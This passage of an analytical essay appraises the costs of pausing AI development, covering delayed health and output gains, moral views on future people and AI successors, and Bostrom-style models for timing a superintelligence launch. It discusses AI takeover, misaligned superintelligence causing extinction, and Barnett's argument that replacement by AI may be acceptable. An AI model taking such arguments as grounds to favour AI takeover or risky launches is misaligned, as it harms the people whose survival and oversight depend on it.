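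Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel used this approach in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) to estimate that a permanent 1% cut in cancer deaths would be worth about $500 billion to present and future Americans. In *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging* (2021), Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair estimated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. They found that slowing ageing could be worth more than eradicating any single disease, because someone who escapes one disease of old age soon faces another unless ageing itself slows.

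These sums are the value of having the improvements permanently, but a pause would only postpone them. At a discount rate of 3%, $500 billion received a year from now is worth about $485 billion today, so delaying the cut in cancer deaths by a year costs roughly $15 billion. Delaying the extra year of life expectancy, worth $38 trillion, by the same amount of time costs about $1.1 trillion. Counting the whole $38 trillion as a cost of the pause would treat a postponed benefit as a lost one and overstate the cost more than thirtyfold.

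This shortcut hides how unevenly the loss falls. Both studies also base their estimates on what Americans would pay for an extra year of life. People with less money can pay less, so the same method would put a lower value on a year of life in Malawi than in the United States.

### Valuing the delay in output

The world economy will produce about $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections reported in Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. The IMF expects it to grow 3.4% in 2027, as reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). To find what a year's delay would cost, an appraiser needs to know how much AI would add to this growth.

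The economist Daron Acemoglu gives one of the lowest estimates. His best-known calculation dates from 2024, and he still expected small gains in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He thinks AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.55% over the next decade. He expects firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1% or 1.5%. The higher figure, spread over ten years, would add 0.15 percentage points a year to growth.

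A middle estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, which ended in February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters usually forecast 2.0% for the medium run, according to the abstract of the working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. AI may not explain all of the half-percentage-point difference, because the respondents may have disagreed with those forecasters about other things.

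At the high end, Amodei projects growth of 10–20% a year, according to a Princeton briefing (2026). Even the bottom of his range is 6.6 percentage points above the IMF's forecast.

The table applies each estimate to the whole world. It assumes that growth would be 3.4% without stronger AI and that the pause delays the start of the extra growth by exactly one year. Amounts are in undiscounted 2026 dollars.

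| Estimate | Growth added by AI, points a year | Output lost in the first year | Output lost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Acemoglu) | 0.15 | $0.19 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| Middle (survey) | 0.5 | $0.62 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
| High (Amodei, bottom of his range) | 6.6 | $8.2 trillion | $130 trillion |

In the middle case, the world economy grows by 3.9% a year without a pause. With a pause, it grows by 3.4% in the first year and 3.9% after that, which leaves it about half a percent smaller. This gap is permanent if AI's boost to growth never fades, but if the boost lasts ten years and then fades, the delayed economy gets its tenth year of extra growth one year late and catches up.

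On the middle estimate, AI would add about $42 trillion to world output over ten years if nobody paused. A one-year pause would forgo $7.4 trillion of that, less than a fifth, or about $6.2 trillion when discounted at 3%. AI would still add the rest, but it is easy to mistakenly count this postponed output as lost.

The high estimate is almost sixty times the low one, so choosing between them matters more than refining the arithmetic. Most economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would find Amodei's figure hard to believe. They put the chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%, and the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year even in that case. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. That is a good reason to give the high estimate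 a low probability, but even a 5% chance of losing $130 trillion adds $6.5 trillion to the expected cost, nearly as much as the whole middle estimate.

The middle figure is probably too high because it applies American forecasts to the whole world. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports that the United States and China made up more than 75% of net AI-related imports last year. The IMF thinks it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand will lead to faster productivity growth. For the United States alone, with an economy of about $31.8 trillion, the middle estimate gives a first-year loss of about $160 billion.

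None of the amounts in the table accounts for the benefits that existing models would still deliver during a pause. Those benefits make up a larger share of low forecasts than of high ones. Acemoglu's forecast does not assume anything like AGI, and he told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". If he is right about both, existing models could deliver much of the small gain he expects, and a pause would delay only part of the $2.2 trillion. Amodei's growth rates depend almost entirely on systems that nobody has built, so a pause could delay nearly all of that growth.

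For the same reason, an appraiser should be careful with a much-quoted estimate from Anthropic. The blogger adhikars11 (2026) reports in *AI Economics* that Anthropic put AI's contribution to US productivity growth at 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, while Acemoglu put it at about 0.06. Anthropic based its estimate on how people already use its model, Claude, and those people could keep using it during a pause.

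Ten years may also be too short a period. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with the speed at which earlier technologies spread. According to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), it projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055, so half of the gain comes after the first decade. As with the slowly spreading treatment, delaying a lasting 3% gain by one year costs 3% of one year's output in total, which would be about $3.7 trillion for the world economy at today's size. Penn Wharton's researchers advise caution because they had little data on AI's early effects.

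Health and output overlap, so adding them can count the same gain twice. Suppose a new drug gives a 60-year-old nurse five more healthy years, and she works for three of them, earning $180,000 in total. If she values each extra year at $150,000, the five are worth $750,000 to her, which already includes what she would buy with her wages. An appraiser who adds her earnings and gets $930,000 counts those wages twice. Only what her work brings to other people, such as the tax she pays, should be added.

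Leaving health out would be at least as serious a mistake. In the middle estimate, a one-year delay costs the United States roughly $1.8 trillion over ten years. Delaying the extra year of life expectancy by the same amount of time costs $1.1 trillion, and hardly any of that would appear in GDP, which measures what people buy and sell and excludes the value of being alive.

### Subtracting the harms that would also come later

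A pause would also delay AI's harms. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, has called AI's effect on employment a "slow moving tsunami" and estimates that it will affect about 40% of jobs worldwide. The Korea Times quotes her as including in that 40% jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's economists expected that, with rapid AI progress, the share of Americans working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some ten million jobs, to AI. In the same scenario, they expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050. Only 2% of US firms had so far cut jobs because of AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The executives in the four-country survey expected employment to fall 0.7% by 2028, or about 1.75 million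 jobs.

An appraiser should subtract only the costs to displaced workers that a GDP forecast leaves out. When a firm replaces a clerk with software, those costs are her distress, the savings she uses up while looking for work, and the extra harm of shifting money from her to the firm's owners, since $1,000 usually matters more to her than to them. Subtracting all her lost wages would overstate the loss, because part of that pay turns up as profit or as lower prices for customers. If she can't find other work, GDP is lower than it could have been, but the forecast already allows for that.

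Delaying job losses, like delaying benefits, affects people differently. A pause might let a 63-year-old clerk retire before the software arrives and so never lose her job to it, while a 30-year-old clerk would keep hers for another year and then lose it.

Pausing would also bring costs of its own. The IMF has warned that shares in AI companies could fall sharply, and on the day it published its October forecasts, South Korea's main stock index fell 5.5% in a sell-off of such shares. A sudden halt to training could set off a larger fall and leave data centres half-built. But the IMF already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so the appraiser should attribute to the pause only the losses beyond those expected from that slowdown.

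These harms should not include the chance of an AI catastrophe. The appraisal weighs that chance separately against the value lost through delay, so subtracting it here would count it twice.

A pause could do more than postpone the job losses if governments used the time to prepare. Of six policies in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists liked job retraining best, with 72% in favour. They expected it to add about 2.76 million Americans to the labour force if AI progressed rapidly. But they put the chance that the government would adopt it at only 10%, so an appraiser who counts better-prepared workers as a benefit of a pause has to explain who would prepare them.

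## Deciding whose benefits count

The estimates so far have covered people who are alive today or will be born soon. Many philosophers would count far more people, and the choice of whom to count can determine whether a pause is worthwhile, regardless of the estimates. The ten-year pause that Barnett would refuse saves 80 million lives in expectation by reducing the risk of extinction, while about 620 million people die during the decade. If only present people count, and every death counts equally, the pause is worthwhile unless AI would have prevented more than about 13% of those deaths. Counting everyone who might ever live can make the pause worthwhile even if AI would have prevented all of them.

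### Counting everyone who might ever live

On an impersonal view, the welfare of everyone who might ever live matters, including people whose existence depends on the choice. The best-known example is total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximize total well-being. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom works out what this theory implies about delaying technology in general.

Bostrom argues that an advanced civilization could use the energy of stars that now shine on nothing alive to support people with good lives, so every moment of delay in settling space is a loss. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lived about a century, each century of delay would mean 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

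That is his cautious figure. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be much larger. He estimates that a civilization could draw 10^42 computing operations per second from one star, and that a human brain performs about 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds at once, and the loss would come to about 10^29 lives a second.

Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) matters more than speed, even though settling space one second sooner would add more lives than any charity could hope to save. Extinction would forfeit all of those lives, while a delay would forfeit only a small fraction of them, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays that people can influence last for years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk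 by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The arithmetic is simple if the future would last a billion years and each year is worth the same, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years.

He concludes that total utilitarians should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, he coined the phrase for the loss from delay, but later writers usually use it to mean the loss from extinction.

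The conclusion depends on counting later lives nearly as much as present ones. Bostrom thinks it holds under some discounting, but an ordinary economic rate would overturn it. At 3% a year, a one-year delay removes about 3% of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about four months. Many utilitarians reject such discounting because they see no reason why suffering should matter less because it happens later.

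Uncertainty about the future has a similar effect, and utilitarians can't reject it. Suppose humanity had a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from something else, even after AI had arrived safely. Humanity could then expect to last about 1,000 years, and reducing AI risk by one percentage point would be worth about ten years of delay. To justify a delay of 10 million years, an appraiser has to assume that a civilization spread across many stars would be almost impossible to destroy.

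Someone who accepts the full figure still has no reason to support a pause that leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, and has a very strong reason to oppose one that raises it, perhaps by letting a less careful developer take the lead. On this view, the case for a pause depends almost entirely on whether it makes catastrophe less likely, and the benefits estimated in the previous section hardly matter.

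### Counting people who exist now

A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the decision. On this view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people who die, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. The view excludes most future people because a long pause would change when couples meet and conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Eventually, almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without the pause, so the pause could not have made their lives better or worse.

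This view favours speed only if living people would share in the benefits. In 2003, Bostrom considered the case where none of them would. Extinction would then take an average of about 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people alive at the time, a loss he compared in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought it rash to assume less than a 1% chance that some of them would survive until people lived vastly longer lives. Even a small chance of so large a gain could be worth a great deal to them. To get it, they would have to avoid dying of old age as well as in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to hurry.

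The two views disagree most about long delays. Suppose that waiting a century would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to zero. On the impersonal view, humanity would give up one century out of perhaps ten million to remove a 20% chance of losing them all. On the person-affecting view, the safe superintelligence that followed would help almost nobody who counts, because nearly all of them would have died during the wait.

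Readers of Bostrom's 2026 paper, which takes the person-affecting view throughout, objected strongly to this result. One observed that the same reasoning would have allowed any earlier generation to gamble with the existence of all its descendants in return for longer lives. A defender of person-affecting views answered that they are not selfish, since people who hold them may devote their lives to helping others. On the defender's account, these people think that helping means making people happy, and that nobody is wronged by never having been born. That is a serious position in philosophy, though few of its supporters would find such a gamble easy to accept.

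### Whether AI successors would count

Barnett disputes the impersonal case for delay on its own terms. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he compares three moral perspectives and finds that only one clearly favours a significant delay. He has since argued that people who support delay on utilitarian grounds are usually relying instead on an attachment to the human species.

Barnett compares AI with an asteroid. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the stars, whereas AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build a civilization of their own. Utilitarians count well-being wherever it occurs, so those systems' lives would count too if they were conscious or had preferences that could be satisfied. Barnett agrees that the deaths of everyone alive would be a disaster. But every generation dies and is replaced by others, and he doubts that replacement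 by AI would be much worse than this from an impartial standpoint. The loss to people alive now would remain, but he thinks they have more to gain from faster development as long as the risk is fairly low.

To defeat the case for delay, Barnett's argument has to show that a future run by AI would be worth at least about as much, in expectation, as one run by humans. If it were worth 90% as much, an AI takeover would forfeit a tenth of the future's value, and avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk would still be worth a million years of delay. Barnett thinks nobody has good evidence about which future would be worth more, and that utilitarians should therefore suspend judgment.

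His critics think there is some evidence. AI systems that seized power by killing people would probably be a bad sample of possible successors, and a society that took its time could design better ones. One critic added that humans have reason to expect their descendants to care about similar things, because they share genes and culture. In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a reader argued that most of the future's value would come from deliberate efforts to create it, and little from by-products of economic activity. The future's value would then depend mostly on what the successors chose to do with their resources. A population of conscious beings that cared only about making more computer chips might produce little that a utilitarian would value.

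The successors might also have no experiences. Barnett replies that, according to many leading theories, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of, which he says makes conscious AI fairly likely. He accepts that utilitarians could argue for delay by assuming that AI would lack consciousness or would cause immense suffering, but he thinks they seldom defend these assumptions.

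Another reply is that a decision to wait can be reversed, while human extinction cannot. A society that waits can study whether AI systems are conscious and hand over to them later. Barnett regards the uncertainty as symmetrical, since delay might entrench human values that turn out to be worse. But humans who had waited could still change their minds, so that mistake would be less permanent than extinction. The reply is weaker as a defense of an indefinite ban, which might never allow the question to be reopened.

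Some critics appeal to the wishes of people alive now, most of whom want humanity to continue. AI systems that do not exist yet have no wishes to frustrate. This argument does not depend on any claim that humans are worth more than machines. It also focuses on present people, who want both to survive and to see their diseases cured.

### Who gains most from speed

A pause would affect people alive now differently depending on their age and health. An 85-year-old woman with heart failure may have two years left, and a ten-year pause would remove almost any chance that AI could save her. Her healthy 22-year-old granddaughter, whose yearly risk of dying is about 0.07%, has a 99.3% chance of surviving the decade. If the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, the granddaughter is better off with it, but her grandmother is much worse off.

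Bostrom draws the same contrast between sick, poor or miserable people and comfortable ones. A person with a hard life gives up less if the gamble fails and gains more if it succeeds. Many philosophers and economists also hold that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Because the people with most to gain from faster development tend to be worse off, giving their benefits extra weight shortens the best delay further.

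On average, people in poor countries have less time left to wait for AI's benefits than people in rich countries. Life expectancy at birth in the poorest countries can be more than 25 years below that in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, so the gap is smaller when comparing the years that people now alive have left, but it does not close.

This argument assumes that poor people would receive the new medicine. A farmer in Malawi would face the full risk of catastrophe as soon as someone launched superintelligence. If the treatments took 20 years to reach her district, she might die before they arrived, and the launch would be a much worse gamble for her than for a patient in Boston. Bostrom does not analyze which countries and people would receive the gains, so his conclusion about the poor is less secure than the one about the old and the sick.

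Prioritarians also have to decide whether age itself makes someone worse off. They could give extra weight to the old for having few years left, which favours faster AI development, or to the young for having lived fewer years so far. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A child of 10 and an adult of 20 both have a condition that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim just because she has lived fewer years.

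He prefers to compare whole lifespans, and by that measure the two patients have equal claims. In rich countries, people of about 80 may then be the worst off. Centenarians have already lived longer than most people will, and children can expect decades of medical progress that today's 80-year-olds will miss. Giving extra weight to shorter lives would therefore again favour faster AI development, although high infant mortality makes the pattern less clear in poor countries.

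### Whether seventy years is a full life

Some people think that dying at 30 is a tragedy but that living far beyond 70 adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On this view, the best delay is considerably longer, because centuries of extra life would lose most of their value, although a better quality of life would still be worth having. Young people would also have the most at stake. If superintelligence killed everyone tomorrow, a 20-year-old would lose 50 of the 70 years that matter most, and a 75-year-old would lose none of them.

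Bostrom thinks people find the view attractive because they associate old age with pain, loneliness and failing health. But he is considering medicine that could restore youthful health, in a world where friends and family would survive too. He sees no reason why a 71st year should lose its value under those conditions. He adds that many old people want to go on living even as things are. Tsevat and colleagues (1998) asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Relatives and others who answered for the patients underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

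This is strong evidence against the claim that life after 70 is worth little to the person living it, but it is a weaker guide when one person's years compete with another's. An 85-year-old patient may value her next year very highly and still think that a hospital with one ventilator should give it to a 25-year-old. A launch decision involves the same kind of choice, because launching early improves the chances of the old at the expense of the young.

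The philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams have written about a related idea, the "fair innings", which holds that someone who would die before reaching a normal lifespan would miss a fair share of life and so has a claim to priority. As Bostrom notes, the fair share would presumably grow if people came to live for 500 years. Until then, the fair innings idea gives the young a claim that does not depend on the last years of life being worthless. The full-cup view also becomes more plausible if AI medicine keeps frail people alive without making them healthy.

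### What the count of life-years leaves out

People care about more than how long they will live. An old man might prefer a later launch for the sake of his grandchildren. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents and grandparents, so a young woman might accept more risk for herself to save her mother. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out, though giving extra weight to older people's wishes might slightly favour waiting.

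Concern for humanity's survival is not offset in this way. Many people would be horrified to learn that no more children would ever be born, even if everyone now alive could live out a comfortable life. A count of life-years therefore leaves out something that matters to people alive today.

The strength of this concern is disputed. Barnett points out that people spend most of their money on themselves and their families and save little for distant generations, while birth rates fall around the world. His critics answer that no household could noticeably improve humanity's chances by saving more, so its spending is weak evidence of what it would choose if it could. They also cite plans to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries. Barnett responds with a thought experiment. In one future, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in a utopia, then dies peacefully, and sentient aliens inherit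 the world. In the other, everyone has two years of misery before a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the first. If he is right, most people do not put the species above everything else, but they might still be willing to give up several years of their own lives to protect it.

Other people may not want the benefits counted on their behalf. Some object to radical life extension on religious grounds, and some would dislike living in a world they no longer understood. Counting 1,400 years of life as a gain for these people substitutes the appraiser's judgment for their own.

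### Consent and public opinion

Neither a launch nor a pause would have the consent of everyone it affected. Individuals can't opt out of either, so consent has to come from a collective decision. The Statement on Superintelligence accordingly makes strong public support one of its conditions for lifting a ban.

That support seems to be missing in the United States. Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with technology and national security, found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable. About 5% favoured fast, unregulated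 development. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its wording deserves scrutiny, but Gallup also found little support for faster development with fewer rules.

Supporting safety rules is still very different from supporting a halt. Gallup asked about slower development without saying which benefits might come later, and someone who accepts "more slowly" might object to waiting five more years for an Alzheimer's drug. A more useful survey would ask people how long a delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk, and would report the answers by age and health. It would also have to include people outside America, because they face the risk too.

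### Giving each outlook some weight

Many people find something right in both the impersonal and the person-affecting views. Bostrom does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and suggests treating it as one part of a more complex position. Combining the two views is difficult because the impersonal view can determine the conclusion even when it is given little weight. If someone gives it a weight of just 1% and adds up lives, the 10^23 people who might live in each future century still count for far more than the eight billion alive today.

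One way to prevent this is to imagine a parliament where each moral view has seats in proportion to how plausible it seems, and delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates for the impersonal view might accept faster development in exchange for much stricter safety testing. This protects present people from being outvoted just because they are outnumbered, although nobody has a settled method for predicting what the delegates would agree to.

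A simpler method is to decide how much present people should sacrifice for future generations, then reduce risk as far as that sacrifice allows. One reader of Bostrom's paper proposed a sacrifice of 10% of life expectancy. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the simplest version of Bostrom's model implies that people who want only to live as long as possible should wait about eight months and launch at a risk of roughly 19%. If they accepted losing a tenth of their life expectancy, they could wait nearly 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

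A tenth of life expectancy is a large sacrifice here, more than 110 years, because life expectancy in the model starts at more than 1,100 years. People willing to give up only one year would wait about 17 months.

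## Calculating how long to wait when delay reduces risk

Those waiting times come from a timing model, a calculation that compares the safety people gain from a little more delay with what they lose in the meantime. They should keep waiting as long as the gain is larger. Published models differ mainly in what they count as a loss.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom lists among earlier work, assumes that humanity can build superintelligence whenever it likes. If the system is aligned, meaning that it acts as its makers intended, humanity is permanently safe; otherwise, everyone dies. While humanity waits, it risks extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The goal is to maximize the chance of ending up safe, which is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds.

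Suppose a launch would have an 80% chance of success today and an 82% chance next year. Waiting a year would then raise the probability of success by a proportional 2.5%. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting is clearly worth it. Decades later, another year might raise the probability only from 99% to 99.05%, which is a smaller gain than the hazard, so humanity should already have launched. The best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in the probability of success equals the yearly background hazard.

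If the risk of a failed launch falls at a steady rate r and the background hazard is h, that moment comes when:

risk at launch = h / (h + r)

With a hazard of 0.1% a year and a risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, humanity should launch superintelligence once the risk is about 0.9%. By the same formula, a government that thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch at about 9%. Publishing a safety technique might therefore reduce the risk enough for such a government to launch while the risk is still too high for humanity.

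### Launching now or never

Bostrom considers the same choice on behalf of people alive now, who lose out if they die before the launch. He starts with a case where they can launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it they have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, they can expect 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a risk of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when:

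(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97.1%. If successful superintelligence gave people only 60 more years of life instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. When Bostrom also assumes that life after the launch would be twice as good, the two limits rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

In a footnote, he allows the risk to be read as the expected share of people who die at the launch. One online reader thought this defeated the argument, and gave the example of an offer to kill 97% of humanity for certain and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In the arithmetic, this offer is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet almost anybody would call it an atrocity. The reader added that the gamble is worse than the massacre, because the massacre's survivors could at least have children.

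Bostrom replied that he meant only to show that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation leaves out how the years are distributed and whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the fiftieth. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. The reader answered that Bostrom's more elaborate models also end in a launch with some risk left, often a large one, so the lottery comparison applies to them too. Neither disputes that a rise in average life expectancy alone is too little to justify a launch.

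Other readers objected that the model counts a failed launch as zero years of life, when some failures could be worse than death. One imagined an AI that served a few powerful people and let them rule everyone else permanently. If a failure were as bad as a success is good, and so counted as minus 1,400 years, the limit would fall from 97% to about 49%. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than the model implies.

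### Choosing the moment

People who can wait have a third option, which is to launch later at a lower risk. Bostrom models this with two death rates. Before the launch, people die at a rate m0 of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and after a successful launch at a rate m1 of 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. The risk of a failed launch starts at p0 and falls at a rate r. If people launch after t years, their life expectancy is:

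E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that the person is still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

The best moment is when a little more waiting would neither raise nor lower E. Suppose the risk has fallen to P. Per year of delay, people gain the year itself, plus r × P × 1,400 years because the launch becomes safer. They lose m0 × (1 − P) × 1,400 years because some of them die before it. Setting the gains equal to the loss and solving for P gives the rule:

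launch when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the risk threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, about 18.6%. At a risk of 5%, delay adds 8 years to people's life expectancy per year of waiting and removes 33, so they should launch at once. At 20%, it adds about 30 and removes 28, so they should wait a little.

The time to wait is (1/r) × ln(p0/threshold), where p0 is the starting risk, r is the rate at which the risk falls, and the threshold is the risk at which waiting longer stops being worthwhile. This gives about 8 months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for 50%. The 8-month wait makes little difference, adding less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The 9.4-year wait raises life expectancy from 700 to about 910 years.

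The rule sets the level of risk at which to launch, so the remaining wait gets shorter as the risk falls. People who start at a 50% risk and plan to wait 9.4 years will face a 45% risk a year later and have 8.4 years to go. One reader worried that the launch would never come, because people alive next year will also have about 40 years left on average, so if waiting three years is best now, it should be best then too. That would be true if the risk stayed the same.

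The table gives the threshold and the best wait for several rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at or below | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
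| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The waiting times are Bostrom's, except for the 31 years given for a starting risk of 95%. His table lists 14.3 years for that risk, but his formula gives 31.4. The 14.3 figure is the correct wait for a starting risk of 80%.

People launch early when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, waiting a decade removes only a hundredth of it, and more than a fifth of the people waiting die in that time. If it falls by 90% a year, they are nearly safe within two years and have no reason to wait longer. The wait is longest when progress is between these extremes. An early launch after fast progress carries a risk of about 1%, but with very slow progress people would launch at a risk of 50% or even 90% because they no longer expected better odds.

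### The 1,400 years and the unknown rate of progress

However long people live after a successful launch, the threshold cannot rise above m0/(m0 + r), which is 19.2% when the risk falls by 10% a year. People starting at a 50% risk would still wait about nine years, because a longer life is also a reason to make sure that the launch succeeds. Several readers called Bostrom's choice of 1,400 years arbitrary. One thought that choosing a million would have meant launching immediately in all but extreme cases, which is wrong for the timing rule.

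The answer would change, however, if superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. The threshold would fall from 18.6% to 6.4%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% would rise from eight months to nearly 11 years. The case for a quick launch therefore depends on medicine that greatly slows ageing and reaches most people, but not on lives of a thousand years or more.

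The rule also assumes that people know the risk and how fast it is falling, but nobody has measured either. The table shows how much the rate of decline matters. At a starting risk of 50%, someone who expects the risk to fall by 1% a year should launch today, while someone who expects it to fall by 10% a year should wait more than nine years. Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the specific numbers.

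Not knowing how fast the risk will fall is a reason to wait, at least for a while. Suppose people facing a 50% risk wait five years. If the risk turns out to fall by only 1% a year, they lose about 47 years of life expectancy compared with launching at once. If it falls by 10% a year, they gain about 175 years. So even if they could learn nothing during the five years, they should wait unless they think the slower rate is at least about four times as likely as the faster one.

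### Leaving out future generations

Binder's and Bostrom's formulas have nearly the same form but give very different answers, because Binder uses the hazard of human extinction and Bostrom uses the hazard of one person's death, which is 25 times as high in these examples. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Binder's threshold implies a wait of 29 years and Bostrom's a wait of eight months.

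Bostrom says he leaves the impersonal view for later work. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this a "deniability clause". He argues that if anyone objects to a reckless conclusion, Bostrom can answer that it only shows where one moral view leads. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis now and postpone the other half. He has nightmares about policymakers using the paper as a guide.

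In replies to other critics, Bostrom noted that several of his earlier papers instead consider mainly future generations, and that working out what follows from a single moral position is normal in philosophy. He also thinks governments do not even act out of concern for everyone now alive, since they do little for people in other countries. These points defend the paper as philosophy, but they defend the surgery comparison less well, because someone who hears only the comparison will not know that it leaves out everyone not yet born.

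Häggström also objects that the model ignores most of people's preferences. He suspects that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and that most would find the question bizarre. He cites no survey, and people's answers might depend heavily on the wording. But the model assumes they would accept far more than 1%, and Bostrom does not test that assumption either.

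Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, nobody in the model can refuse the gamble. Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not ask for unanimous consent, because that would amount to a ban.

### Discounting, better lives and fear of loss

At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40 years, rather than 35 times as much, because most of the extra years are centuries away. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, this lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to about 44%. The timing rule changes less. Bostrom adds the discount rate to its denominator, which lowers the risk threshold for launching from 18.6% to 15.1% when the risk falls by 10% a year, so people wait longer.

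If life would be better after the launch, people have a reason to hurry, because they lose something by waiting even if they survive the wait. If life would be twice as good, the threshold rises to 24.7%. Further improvements raise it by less and less. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the threshold would be only about 34%, and people facing a 50% risk would wait more than three years to improve their chance of living to enjoy it.

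Discounting can therefore lengthen or shorten the wait. If superintelligence only extends life, impatient people wait longer because they care less about the distant extra years. If it also makes life much better, they launch earlier because they want the improvement soon.

Bostrom then takes into account that people fear losing years of life more than they want to gain the same number. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. He gives each additional quality-adjusted year a little less value than the one before, by an amount that health economists have estimated from people's choices. The table adds the changes one at a time, with safety progress of 10% a year throughout.

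| What the model includes | Risk at launch, from 50% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 24.7% | none | 6.7 years |
| Plus declining value of extra years | 20.6% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

From a starting risk of 50%, all four versions give a wait of roughly 7 to 11 years. Varying the rate of safety progress produces a much wider range, so an appraiser should spend more effort estimating that rate than choosing a discount rate.

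### Building the system and pausing before its release

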